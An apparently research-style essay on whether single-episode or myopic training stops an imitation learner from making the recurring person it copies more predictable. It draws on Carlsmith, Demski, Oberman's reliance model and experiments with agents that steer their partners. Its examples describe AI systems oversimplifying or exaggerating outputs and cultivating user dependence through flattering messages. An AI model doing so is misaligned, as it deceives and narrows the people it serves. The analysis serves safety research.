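# Episode boundaries and myopia as protection against influencing a recurring human demonstrator

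## How an imitating machine could gain by changing the person it copies

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as a person would. A computer records what someone faces at each moment of a task and what they do, and a training algorithm fits a model to the record. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the aim as approximating the expert's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In one of its examples, an expert driver turns right at a crossroads, so the training data contain "turn right" for that situation, and the learner should come to do the same. In general, such a learner is not supposed to outperform its expert. This limit is part of the appeal for safety, since a faithful copy of a person who would never do something dangerous would not do it either.

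The person who supplies the behaviour is the *demonstrator* (the survey's term is "expert", but the argument below doesn't require the person to be good at the task). During training, the learner produces an output, and the algorithm computes the *imitation loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from what the demonstrator does. The algorithm then makes an *update*, a small change to the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss. An *episode* is the stretch of activity after which this scoring happens, such as one answered question or one drive across town.

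In the simplest arrangement, the demonstrator makes all the recordings before training starts, so nothing the learner does can alter them. In many other arrangements the demonstrator is *recurring*, meaning that the same person appears in episode after episode. Companies that need labelled data pay the same workers to label batch after batch. Some training schemes let the learner act and repeatedly ask the demonstrator what they would have done instead, because recordings of good driving, for example, contain few examples of how to recover from a skid. A model of one particular user can learn only from that user.

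Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, built models of this last sort. They collected a month of phone screenshots from each of 20 people, about 360,000 actions in all, and trained a separate model for each person to predict that person's next action. They also released a version that keeps learning in the background from its user's actions and never clears its memory, and a simple assistant that carries out the predicted actions for the user. If someone ran the two together, the model's output would reach the same person whose later behavior it trains on.

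The code editor Cursor runs a similar loop commercially, at far larger scale. Its model predicts a programmer's next action and shows the prediction as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the acceptances and rejections for the next training step. Training rewards accepted suggestions rather than resemblance to the programmer, so this is not a pure case of imitation. But the programmers do come back, so each new version learns from people who have been working with the last one.

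### Two ways to lower the loss

When a learner outputs probabilities, the usual measure is log loss. If the learner gave probability *q* to the action that the demonstrator then took, the loss is −log₂ *q*, in bits. Certainty in the right action costs 0 bits, a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one quarter costs 2. Averaged over everything the demonstrator might do, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

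expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the demonstrator's true distribution over actions and q is the learner's. The second term, D, is the extra loss from predicting the person wrongly, and it falls to zero when q matches p. The first term, H, is the entropy of the person's choices, which measures how much they vary in ways the learner cannot predict. Better prediction cannot reduce the loss below H.

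The loss can fall because the learner predicts the person better, which shrinks D, or because the person becomes more predictable, which shrinks H. Designers intend the first, but an equal drop in H improves the score just as much.

H can matter a great deal in practice. Shaikh's team scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity with what the person really did next, and models trained on two weeks of their own user's behaviour averaged 0.38. One participant used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. For that participant Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no training on the person and only the last few actions to go on, scored 0.40. To a predictor, a sufficiently monotonous user can be worth more than two weeks of study. (The models had made nobody monotonous here: the screenshots date from 2021, well before the models existed.)

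In a 2020 online discussion, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to this incentive in a training scheme where a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model while working out an answer. He said that a model optimising for the lowest loss across episodes would give simpler answers, because that would make its task easier. The person builds an answer out of the model's answers, so simpler answers from the model lead to simpler behaviour for it to copy.

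*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) gives a more everyday example, in which a machine sometimes hands a person a plan and later has to imitate the person carrying it out. The person is easier to imitate when the plan is simple, so a machine that counted later episodes would have a reason to hand over a simple plan even when the person it copies would have written a better one. Xu and Hubinger write that a *myopic* machine, which gives no weight to anything beyond the present, would never "imitate poorly now" to make a later task easier. Most of their essay, though, concerns ways in which myopia could fail to give the expected protection.

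### The four methods

Neither statement puts a size on the gain. An invented example does, and the arithmetic is easy enough to carry around.

Suppose an analyst receives one problem a week and solves it by one of four methods, each used equally often and with no detectable pattern. Each week is an episode. The machine assigns a probability to each method, and the analyst reads these probabilities only after choosing one. A perfect imitator gives each method 25 percent and has a log loss of 2 bits every week.

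Now suppose the machine oversimplifies in the first week, giving a probability of about 47 percent to each of two methods and about 3 percent to each of the other two. Its average loss that week is 3 bits, one more than necessary. But the analyst reads the output, takes it for a fair picture of good practice, and drops the two methods that were given low probabilities. From then on the analyst chooses evenly between the remaining two, and a perfect imitator loses only 1 bit a week.

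| | Episode 1 | Each of episodes 2 to 10 | Total over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 20 bits |
| Oversimplified answer | 3 bits | 1 bit | 12 bits |

Accepting a worse score in this episode in order to change the demonstrator and score better in later ones is an *investment*. Here, the investment adds one bit of loss in the first episode and saves nine bits in later ones. A *single-episode* or *myopic* objective counts only the loss of the current episode, so it ranks the honest answer higher in the first episode (2 bits of loss against 3), whereas an objective that adds up the loss over all ten episodes ranks it lower.

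Neither total measures what happened to the analyst. If the abandoned methods were right for some of the problems, the score improves even though the work gets worse.

The example favors the investor by assuming that a single answer changes the analyst, that the change is permanent, and that it makes the analyst more predictable. How realistic are these assumptions?

Experimental evidence suggests that text prediction can make people's writing easier to predict. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people each wrote captions for twelve photographs on a touchscreen keyboard that showed three suggested words always, only when the system was confident, or never. A word counted as predictable if the system would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not suggestions were shown. About 61 percent of words were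 predictable when suggestions were always shown, compared with 55 percent when they never were, and a caption of about 14 words contained roughly one fewer unpredictable word. For example, people wrote "man" where they might have written "hitter" or "baseball player". The shift was modest, the task was short and artificial, and the researchers do not claim that commercial keyboards have the same effect.

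People also pick up more from AI suggestions than the words they accept. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that exposure to AI suggestions on a topic strongly predicts whether the topic appears in the finished essay, even after controlling for text the writer accepted directly. This is closer to the example, where the analyst never copies the machine's output but comes away with a different idea of which methods are worth using.

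The evidence that such changes are permanent is weaker. *Technohybridism* (2026) reviews research on how AI changes people's writing and notes that the studies usually cover single sessions or bounded samples. Some effects do continue after the AI is taken away. In randomised experiments with 1,222 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI help with mathematics or reading and then lost it performed worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. But people who perform worse or give up more often without help are not necessarily easier to predict.

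Influence can also backfire on the machine. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it affects the outcome it forecasts, and *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses both predictions that people fulfil and predictions that they defeat. An analyst who resented being pigeonholed by the machine might take up a fifth method out of spite, and the machine would then lose both from its attempt to influence the analyst and from the analyst's reaction. The numbers in my example illustrate only that such influence can benefit the machine, not that it typically does.

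### Influence, incentive and intention

The keyboard in the captioning experiment made people more predictable but did not benefit from it. The experimenters had trained its language model beforehand on a fixed collection of image captions and did not update it based on what the participants typed. This was only *influence*, meaning that the system's output changed what people did.

A machine has an *incentive* to influence the person it copies only if doing so improves its score. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say informally that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that a system receives during training. One of their examples is a recommender system that could benefit from making its users more predictable. This kind of incentive depends on the whole training arrangement,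 including the person. The table above shows one (12 is less than 20), whatever kind of model is doing the imitating. If the machine's output did not affect the analyst, the incentive would disappear, because oversimplifying would raise the loss by a bit with no offsetting reduction.

A learner that has an incentive does not necessarily act on it. Carroll's team note that it may have too little data, training or capacity, or that its training may settle on a passable solution and never find the better one. Experiments on hidden incentives have shown that the learning rule also affects whether a learner acts on an incentive.

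*Intention* requires still more. Carroll and colleagues attribute an intention to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is no claim about the system's mind or moral status. They also mention a test that suits the analyst example, which is whether the system would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose oversimplified answers stopped having any effect on the analyst, and the machine had the information to detect this. A machine that oversimplified in order to change the analyst would stop, but one that did so because it was a mediocre model, or because its training data were full of oversimplified answers, would continue. Training could also reinforce oversimplifying for its effect on the analyst in a machine that plans nothing, so evidence that a system has no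 such intention does not settle whether it will narrow the people it copies.

Scoring the learner on one episode at a time targets its incentive to change the person it copies. It doesn't reduce the learner's power to influence people, and it affects intention only indirectly, through whatever aims training happens to produce. In theory, it works in the analyst example because 2 bits is better than 3. In training, however, the analyst returns the following week, and the model carries the effects of every earlier update. It is therefore unclear whether scoring single episodes removes the reason to invest in changing a person who returns in many of them. The argument that it does has four premises, each of which could fail.

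## The argument that a single-episode objective removes the gain

Scoring the analyst's machine one week at a time is supposed to take away its gain from oversimplifying. The argument goes like this:

1. The update rule responds only to the current episode's loss.
2. No outer process selects among learners on the basis of losses that earlier influence has lowered.
3. The trained model acquires no aims that reach past the episode.
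4. Changing the demonstrator pays only in later episodes.

So the learner has no reason to invest in changing the demonstrator.

Strictly, the conclusion needs only premises 1 to 3, since an investment by definition brings its benefit in a later episode. But without premise 4 the conclusion would offer little protection, because if changing the analyst lowered the loss in the same week, the machine could have an incentive to do it without any investment.

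### Which episode?

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training directly pushes the model to care about the consequences of its actions. This span depends on how the training updates work, so designers have to discover it rather than choose it.

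If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after July can alter an update. It may be far shorter, because a consequence falls inside the episode only if it affects an update that rewards or punishes the action that produced the consequence.

Suppose the analyst's company adds up the losses over four weeks and adjusts each of the machine's answers according to the total that followed it. The incentivized episode is now about a month, even if the company calls a week an episode. Oversimplifying in the first week lowers the month's total from 8 bits to 6, and training credits the first answer with that reduction.

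Training can also create a long incentivized episode that designers did not choose. A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Carlsmith understands it, training a transformer, the standard design for such models, also pushes the model to use its computation in ways that help with later tokens. If so, it would be a mistake to treat each prediction as a separate episode, because the incentivized episode includes later tokens too.

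Carlsmith's definition leaves out the case where a supervisor predicts where an action will lead and rewards it straight away, so that training favours long-term results before they occur. This is less of a worry with imitation loss than with ratings, because the loss measures how closely the output matches what the demonstrator did, and nobody has to judge where the output will lead.

### One for today or ten for tomorrow

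Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day is an intuitive episode. The day's reward depends on today's choice and yesterday's:

| Today's choice | Yesterday's agent gave 10 | Yesterday's agent took 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Give 10 | 10 | 0 |

Over ten days, an agent that always gives collects 90 points and an agent that always takes collects 10. Yet on any one day, taking earns one more point than giving.

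Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that at least some training algorithms do not teach the agent to give, even though givers end up with far more reward. Basic *policy gradient* methods, for example, make an action more likely when the reward that came with it was high. On the first day, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0, so the update favours taking. On the next day, taking earns 11 and giving earns 10 if the agent gave the day before, or 1 and 0 if it took, so the update again favours taking. No update credits the earlier choice to give for the next day's higher reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested simple agents in a close variant of this game, and the basic learners settled on the immediate reward.

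Carlsmith remains unsure about the case where the agent can't tell whether yesterday's agent gave it anything, and the size of each update depends on how far the reward exceeded expectations. The 10 points that a giver receives on a good day might then encourage more giving.

If the agent gives half the time, its average reward is 5.5. Giving beats that average by 4.5 points on a good day and falls short by 5.5 on a bad one. Taking beats it by 5.5 on a good day and falls short by 4.5 on a bad one. Good and bad days are equally likely, so on average giving earns half a point less than 5.5 and taking earns half a point more.

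The worry therefore doesn't overturn the result, though it does show that the one-point difference is hard to detect amid ten-point swings due to luck. The calculation also assumes that today's choice is independent of whether the day is good or bad. An agent that tends to repeat its choices has more good days during periods when it gives, so some supposedly myopic learning rules can learn to give.

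### What the boundary cuts

The same reasoning can be made exact for an imitator. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and hₜ for the demonstrator's state in episode t, meaning everything about the person that affects what they will do, such as their habits and how far they rely on the machine. The expected imitation loss in episode t is L(θ, hₜ). To keep things simple, suppose the model uses the same θ throughout. The total loss is then

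J(θ) = Σₜ L(θ, hₜ)

Every state after the first depends on the machine's earlier outputs, and so on θ. By the chain rule, the slope of the total loss has two parts:

dJ/dθ = Σₜ ∂L/∂θ + Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)(dhₜ/dθ)

The first sum is the direct effect, which is how each episode's loss changes with θ if the person stays the same. The second is the indirect effect, which is how θ changes the person, multiplied by how that change alters the loss. Training on the total loss would use both. Single-episode training treats the person's state each week as given, so it uses only the direct effect.

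For an imitator, the split between direct and indirect effects corresponds to the two parts of the expected loss, D (the learner's prediction error) and H (the person's own variability). With the person held fixed, changing θ can only change D, so the direct effect rewards only better prediction. All the reward for making the person less varied comes through the indirect effect.

Suppose the analyst favours two of the four methods, using each of them 30 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent. Each week, the analyst's habits move halfway towards the machine's report. An honest report would be 30, 30, 20 and 20. If the machine exaggerates slightly and reports 32, 32, 18 and 18, its loss that week rises by about 0.005 bits. The analyst then shifts to 31, 31, 19 and 19, and the lowest achievable loss the following week falls by about 0.013 bits.

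A small exaggeration barely raises the direct loss, because the honest answer minimizes that loss and the curve is flat there. The effect on the analyst, however, is proportional to the size of the exaggeration. A learner trained on total loss would therefore drift away from the honest answer even if it started there. If updates follow only the direct effect, the slope is zero at the honest answer, and the next update after any deviation pushes the learner back toward it.

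The 0.013 bits saved in the second week lower the loss by the same amount whatever the machine then predicts, so their gradient is zero and they do not affect the update. This makes the pure imitator better protected than Carlsmith's agent, whose updates depend on the size of the reward and so are affected a good deal by luck. Cursor's model, which learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, is closer to Carlsmith's agent.

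Researchers studying performative prediction have derived the same split for nearly the opposite purpose. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) divide the slope of a deployed model's loss into a direct part and a part that comes from the shift in the data. Ordinary repeated gradient descent uses only the direct part, which they treat as a defect. In a toy example with one adjustable number, leaving out the second part makes training settle on a value twice as far from zero as the best one. Their algorithm estimates the missing part from how the data shifted across recent versions of the model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also proposes an algorithm that estimates both parts.

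Izzo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default, therefore charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. An algorithm that follows the missing part can improve its score through effects like this one. Used on an imitator with a recurring demonstrator, it could restore the gain that the episode boundary was meant to remove. Whether Premise 1 is true therefore depends on the algorithm, and some researchers are working on algorithms that would make it false.

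Izzo's team assume that the data depend only on the model now in use, but people remember earlier ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for this by letting the population respond to the history of released models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes their setup as a decision process in which the current population is the state and releasing a model is the action. The demonstrator's state h plays the same role for a single person. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes no assumption about how the data depend on past models. The decomposition above also allows for long memories. If a suggestion from March still shapes the analyst's work in June, that influence is part of June's dhₜ/dθ, which single-episode training drops.

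Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), which its author labels "very rough intuitions", describes what this might look like inside a neural network. Suppose some part of the network makes this week's answer slightly worse and next week's much easier. Next week's update strengthens whichever parts take advantage of the easier task, and those need not be the parts that made it easier. Demski compares the parts that take advantage to parasites. The part that made the task easier takes the whole penalty for this week's worse answer but shares the benefit next week. Meanwhile, parts that gave the better answer this week grow stronger and can eventually take over. The behavior could survive if the same part happened to both make the task easier and take advantage of it, but Demski considers that situation fragile.

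### What the decomposition leaves open

The decomposition supports only premise 1. Gradient descent updates depend on the slope of the loss, but a company that trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest loss is comparing *levels* of loss, which do reflect the 0.013 bits. Premise 2 therefore has to rule out this kind of selection separately.

Premise 3 is about what the model ends up aiming at, which training doesn't fully determine. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) contrasts models that seek the best return on a single action with models that seek reward over a whole episode, and notes that the two typically behave alike. Ordinary good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead a model aims.

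Premise 4 fails if the analyst reads the machine's output before choosing a method. The analyst then changes within the episode, so the current week's loss already includes the benefit.

### Zero discounting, episode cuts and independent data

People use "myopic" for several arrangements that protect against different things. In a follow-up to *Partial Agency*, Demski proposed a general way to describe them. For a series of decisions and a series of rewards, fₙ(i) is the weight of reward i in decision n.

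Demski's "absolute" myopia gives a weight of 1 to the reward for the decision itself and 0 to every other reward. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to a *discount factor* of zero. The discount factor multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a factor of zero removes all but the immediate reward. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value and one fifty steps away for about half a percent. *Partial Agency* describes this gradual decline as a "soft" episode boundary. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents with a discount factor of zero "time-limited myopic".

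A cut between episodes is more permissive than zero discounting, because the machine still gives full weight to all rewards in the current episode and none to rewards in other episodes. If the analyst brought the machine a problem every day and the company treated a week as one episode, the machine could gain by oversimplifying on Monday to make the analyst more predictable from Tuesday to Friday. Zero discounting would remove that gain too. The two arrangements are the same when each episode has only one scored answer, as in the original example.

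Both count as myopic under Demski's broader definition, which requires that a reward's weight depend on which decision is being made. With weekly episodes, the second week's score has no weight in the first week's decision and full weight in the second week's. An objective that adds up the scores from all the weeks gives each score the same weight in every decision, so it isn't myopic.

Data are independent and identically distributed when every episode's data come from the same source, whatever happened in earlier episodes. This is a property of the data, not of the objective. Recordings that the demonstrator made before training can have this property, but demonstrations from a person who reads the machine's answers every week don't.

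Krueger and colleagues classify the incentive to change the source as absent when the data are independent of the learner's outputs. They classify it as present when those outputs affect later data, even if the learner is myopic and may behave as if the incentive were absent. In the symbols above, dhₜ/dθ is zero with independent data, whereas an episode cut leaves dhₜ/dθ unchanged but training leaves it out. A change of algorithm can therefore bring the incentive back in the myopic case, but not with independent data, because the learner has no influence on people to gain from.

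Demski at first accepted that independent data explained why learners are myopic, then changed his mind. A learner that predicts a series one item at a time can be myopic even though the items are not independent. He also distinguishes looking ahead from remembering. The machine could keep years of notes on the analyst and still receive credit only for this week's prediction. Wiping a model's memory between episodes is therefore no substitute for limiting its credit to the current episode.

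### The person may still change

Even if all four premises are true, the analyst may still change. Krueger's team point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to change them, because people also change for good reasons, such as hearing a good argument.

The analyst who moves halfway towards the machine's report shows how habits can change without any investment. A perfectly accurate machine would report the analyst's existing habits, so they wouldn't change. But a real machine makes mistakes. If it accidentally overstates one method, the analyst uses that method a little more, and the following week the machine learns the new habit as the correct answer. Nothing in the direct effect pulls the analyst back towards the old mix, so the habits can drift with each mistake. A method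 that falls out of use may never return, because neither the analyst nor the machine will bring it up again.

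## How many meetings it takes before influence pays

Whether a machine gains overall from changing someone depends on how many later meetings count. In the four-method example, the machine that oversimplifies recovers its initial loss after two weeks and is ahead after three.

Most influence is probably slower than that. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an advisor that can only talk, and calculates how long a relationship must last for the advisor to benefit from making a person more dependent on it.

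### Answering and cultivating

The central quantity in Oberman's model is εₜ, the fraction of a person's behaviour in round t that follows the advice. At 0 the person ignores the advisor, and at 1 the person does whatever it recommends. Reliance changes from round to round:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. The factor 1 − εₜ is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as this share shrinks. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later could not work out the route alone.

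Each round, the advisor sends either an *answer* or a *cultivating* message. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance (η = 0). A cultivating message is engaging or flattering and builds reliance, but is slightly less useful, so the user's approval drops by c. The advisor's reward is the user's approval, which includes a bonus of α times the current reliance. Oberman assumes this bonus, reasoning that people who already defer to an advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher.

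Cultivating therefore gives up c now in return for a slightly larger bonus in every later round. How much the later rounds are worth depends on the discount factor γ. If the relationship has no end, cultivating is worthwhile only when γ exceeds a patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An advisor at or below this threshold does best by always answering. Above it, and if reliance never fades (δ = 0), the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches

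ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

and to answer from then on. The advisor stops because each new message has less behaviour left to win over, and eventually the gain no longer covers c.

Oberman's worked example uses α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, which puts the patience threshold at about 0.909. An advisor with γ = 0.95 is above this threshold, and its stopping point ε̂ is about 0.47. If the person starts out ignoring it, the advisor cultivates for 64 rounds in a row before it switches to answering. At γ = 0.99, it would continue until about 90 percent of the person's behaviour followed the advice.

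### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Now suppose that something returns the person's reliance to zero every τ rounds. A cultivating message in the first round can earn its cost back only in the remaining τ − 1 rounds. Oberman proves that cultivating is strictly profitable only if τ is greater than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the numbers above, τ* is about 15.6. The best policy never cultivates in 15-round sessions, and in 16-round sessions it does.

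The arithmetic is easy to check. Cultivating in the first round costs 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. After discounting, the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session are worth 0.097 in total, just short of the cost. One more round brings the total to 0.102. (Without discounting, ten later rounds would have been enough to break even.)

The advisor's policy changes abruptly when the session length reaches 16 rounds, but the effect on the person is small. The advisor sends one cultivating message, in the first round, and reliance reaches 1 percent. By the second round, too little of the session remains for another cultivating message to be worthwhile. In a 30-round session, by the same reasoning, the advisor sends 12 cultivating messages and reliance reaches about 11 percent.

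A designer couldn't simply adopt 15 rounds as a safe length, because the threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If cultivating meant giving up 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would already be worthwhile in sessions of seven rounds. Oberman chose the numbers to illustrate the theorem and did not estimate them from data on people.

### What the reset leaves in place

The 15-round result is about the advisor's best policy. An advisor that has learned a worse policy, or that wants something other than approval, might cultivate in every round anyway, and the reset doesn't prevent it. Oberman shows that reliance within a session can reach

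1 − (1 − η)^(τ − 1) × (1 − ε₀)

where ε₀ is the reliance that the person still has just after the reset. In the worked example this comes to 13 percent by the last round of a 15-round session. If messages were ten times as effective at building reliance, it would be 77 percent. It would be 57 percent with the original messages if the person began the session already following half of the advice.

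The reset also does not undo steering that has already happened. Oberman's proof uses a world with one good state and one bad state, and no way back from the bad one. The advisor always recommends the bad state and builds reliance during each session. Every session gives it at least a small chance, η, of succeeding, so over enough sessions the person almost certainly ends up in the bad state, even though each session starts from zero reliance. With η = 0.01, the chance of still being in the good state after 100 sessions is at most 37 percent. Similarly, restoring an analyst's independence would not recover years of records the analyst had already deleted on the machine's advice.

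Oberman compares the reset with a fixed cap on reliance, which has a different weakness. The cap limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the advisor still has a reason to build reliance up to the limit. The cap also doesn't undo past steering.

### From approval to imitation

By assumption, the reward of Oberman's advisor rises by the same amount with each additional percentage point of reliance. An imitator gains only if reliance makes the person easier to predict.

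Suppose the analyst uses the machine's last recommended method in a share ε of weeks, and otherwise picks among all four methods at random with equal probability. Raising ε from 0 to 1 percent reduces the unpredictability of the analyst's choices by only about 0.0002 bits. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent reduces it by about 0.018 bits, some eighty times as much. Oberman's advisor has its best opportunities at the start, when the most behaviour is left to influence. By contrast, this imitator would gain almost nothing from a small effort to influence the analyst, but could gain a great deal from a large one.

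Small investments are much more attractive if the analyst already favours a method, as they were in the earlier example of the slightly exaggerated report. If the analyst uses one method 40 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each, the first percentage point of reliance on the favourite saves about 0.006 bits.

The model also covers only cases where advice changes behaviour because people follow it. It leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It also leaves out changes in what people want, so the analyst who gets a new idea of good practice from the machine's output falls at least partly outside it.

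The figure of 15 rounds therefore doesn't carry over to imitation, but the condition for influence to be worthwhile does. Influencing the person benefits the learner if the initial loss is less than the discounted sum of later gains, counting only gains that the learner gets credit for and that occur while the person stays changed.

### Shortening the objective or resetting the person

That condition suggests two ways to remove the incentive. Designers can shorten the period the objective covers so that it excludes later savings, or they can reset the person so that no later savings occur. Oberman calls the reset a "memory wipe", but it returns the person's reliance to its earlier level. Deleting an assistant's stored conversations does not make the driver start checking directions again, though it may make the driver's current reliance harder for the machine to estimate.

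The table compares the two measures using Oberman's equations and the same numbers. It gives the reliance at which the best policy stops cultivating, for a person whose reliance starts at zero and never fades by itself.

| Arrangement | 15-round sessions | 30-round sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective covers all sessions, person not reset | 47% | 47% |
| Objective covers one session, person not reset | 0% | 32% |
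| Person reset to zero after every session | 0% | 11% |

Limiting the advisor's objective to the current session protects the person as well as a reset would when sessions last 15 rounds, but not when they last 30. In a 30-round session, cultivating reliance is worthwhile for the advisor within that session alone, and without a reset the next session starts from the reliance that the last one built. Reliance therefore climbs from one session to the next, even though the advisor never plans beyond the current one, until about a third of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

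The original analyst example has one scored answer per episode, so τ is 1 and there is no later round in which influence could be rewarded. The protection weakens as designers put more scored interactions with the same person into each episode.

Resetting a person is also much harder than resetting a machine. In Oberman's model, reliance fades between sessions, but the model doesn't specify how long the gap must be. Oberman acknowledges that even if reliance fell to zero, the person would still lack any skills that had decayed through disuse.

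### Partners that adapt between meetings

Several groups have trained machines on reward summed over repeated meetings with a partner that adapts. The machines were trained to win games or complete tasks, not to imitate anyone, but some of the experiments directly compare a long-horizon objective with a short-horizon one.

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to predict how its partner's strategy would change from one meeting to the next. One version maximised the reward of the current meeting, while the other maximised discounted reward across meetings.

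In one simulation, the learner chased a hidden target on a circle and lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target. If it finished a meeting inside the circle, the target moved one step clockwise before the next meeting, and if it finished outside, the target moved one step counterclockwise. The learner's starting point was closer to some target positions than to others. The version with a single-meeting objective went exactly to the target every time. The version with the longer objective deliberately stopped a little short or went a little too far, which kept the target moving back and forth near the starting point. It was less accurate in each meeting but earned more reward overall.

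Xie's team repeated the comparison with two robot arms playing air hockey. The learner defended and earned a bonus for blocking on the left. The attacking robot always aimed away from the spot where the learner had last blocked. With the single-meeting objective, shots were spread evenly across the left, middle and right, and the learner averaged a reward of 1.0 per meeting. With the longer objective, the learner drew 41 percent of shots to the left and averaged 1.15.

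In simulated driving, all of the partner's possible strategies were equally good for the learner, and the two versions of the learner performed alike. A long objective produces influence only when some partner strategies are better for the learner than others. This is always the case for an imitator, because it does better when the person is more predictable.

The partners in these experiments followed simple programmed rules. Xie's team also tested the air-hockey robot against a human expert, but only in its single-meeting version, which blocked 29 of 40 shots. The influencing version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed too often when a person's shots were imperfect.

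Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, studied an incentive closer to the imitator's. They added a *stability reward*, which penalised the learner whenever its estimate of the partner's strategy changed between meetings. A stable partner is easier to learn about. Across seven simulated tasks, the learner did about as well as, or better than, one that could see the partner's true strategy.

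One of these tasks also shows how easily a learner can miss a behaviour that lowers its reward at first but raises it later. The partner used a code to tell the learner where to go, and the code kept changing unless the learner first made a detour past the partner. With the stability reward, the learner began making the detour after about 250 meetings. Xie's method, which maximised only task reward across meetings, found the detour after about 1,250 meetings and then abandoned it, because the detour lowered the task reward before the learner had learned to use a stable code.

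An imitator's loss already falls when the person becomes less variable, so it needs no added stability reward. In that respect, an imitator trained on many episodes resembles Wang's learner more than Xie's. The match isn't exact, because a person who strictly alternates between two methods is perfectly predictable but never stable in Wang's sense.

Later work extended the objective further. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) again trained robots on reward across repeated meetings, on the reasoning that such robots "will naturally influence" their partners. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scored agents on long-run average reward, which includes their effect on the strategies their partners finally settle into.

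### Drivers who stop giving way

People adapt in ways that make them harder to influence than programmed partners. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share simulated roads with an autonomous car designed to slow them down. The car planned each meeting separately, using a model in which people always respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way. Forty-five people took part online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, each for 36 meetings. They gave way at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often and the in-person drivers got significantly further along the road.

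The researchers then built a planner that modelled how its behaviour would change the driver in later meetings. Twenty people drove alongside this planner and two short-sighted ones, meeting each of them 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The long-term planner slowed drivers significantly more than the other two did and still had an effect at the end. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective's length, because the planners also used different models of the driver.

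Drivers found the long-term planner harder to predict. In a smaller study, Sagheb's team explicitly rewarded a drone for keeping people uncertain about its goals. Over 25 meetings with each of 11 people, this drone had to back away less often than a short-sighted one. Both the long-term planner and the rewarded drone kept their influence partly by being unpredictable. This strategy would be awkward for an imitator, because erratic output raises its loss.

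In Oberman's model, a positive δ means that influence wears off, and even a small δ can stop an advisor from cultivating. If 5 percent of reliance faded each round, the patience threshold in the worked example would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, so the advisor with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate, however long the relationship lasted. People can also actively resist influence, as Sagheb's drivers did when they learned how to get past the car. Such resistance can make an investment in influence fail even when the objective covers enough rounds to reward it.

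### Language models trained across episodes

*Opponent shaping* research studies agents that steer how other agents learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that some methods build the other agent's learning rule into the shaping agent's own updates, while others extend the shaping agent's objective to cover several of the other agent's updates.

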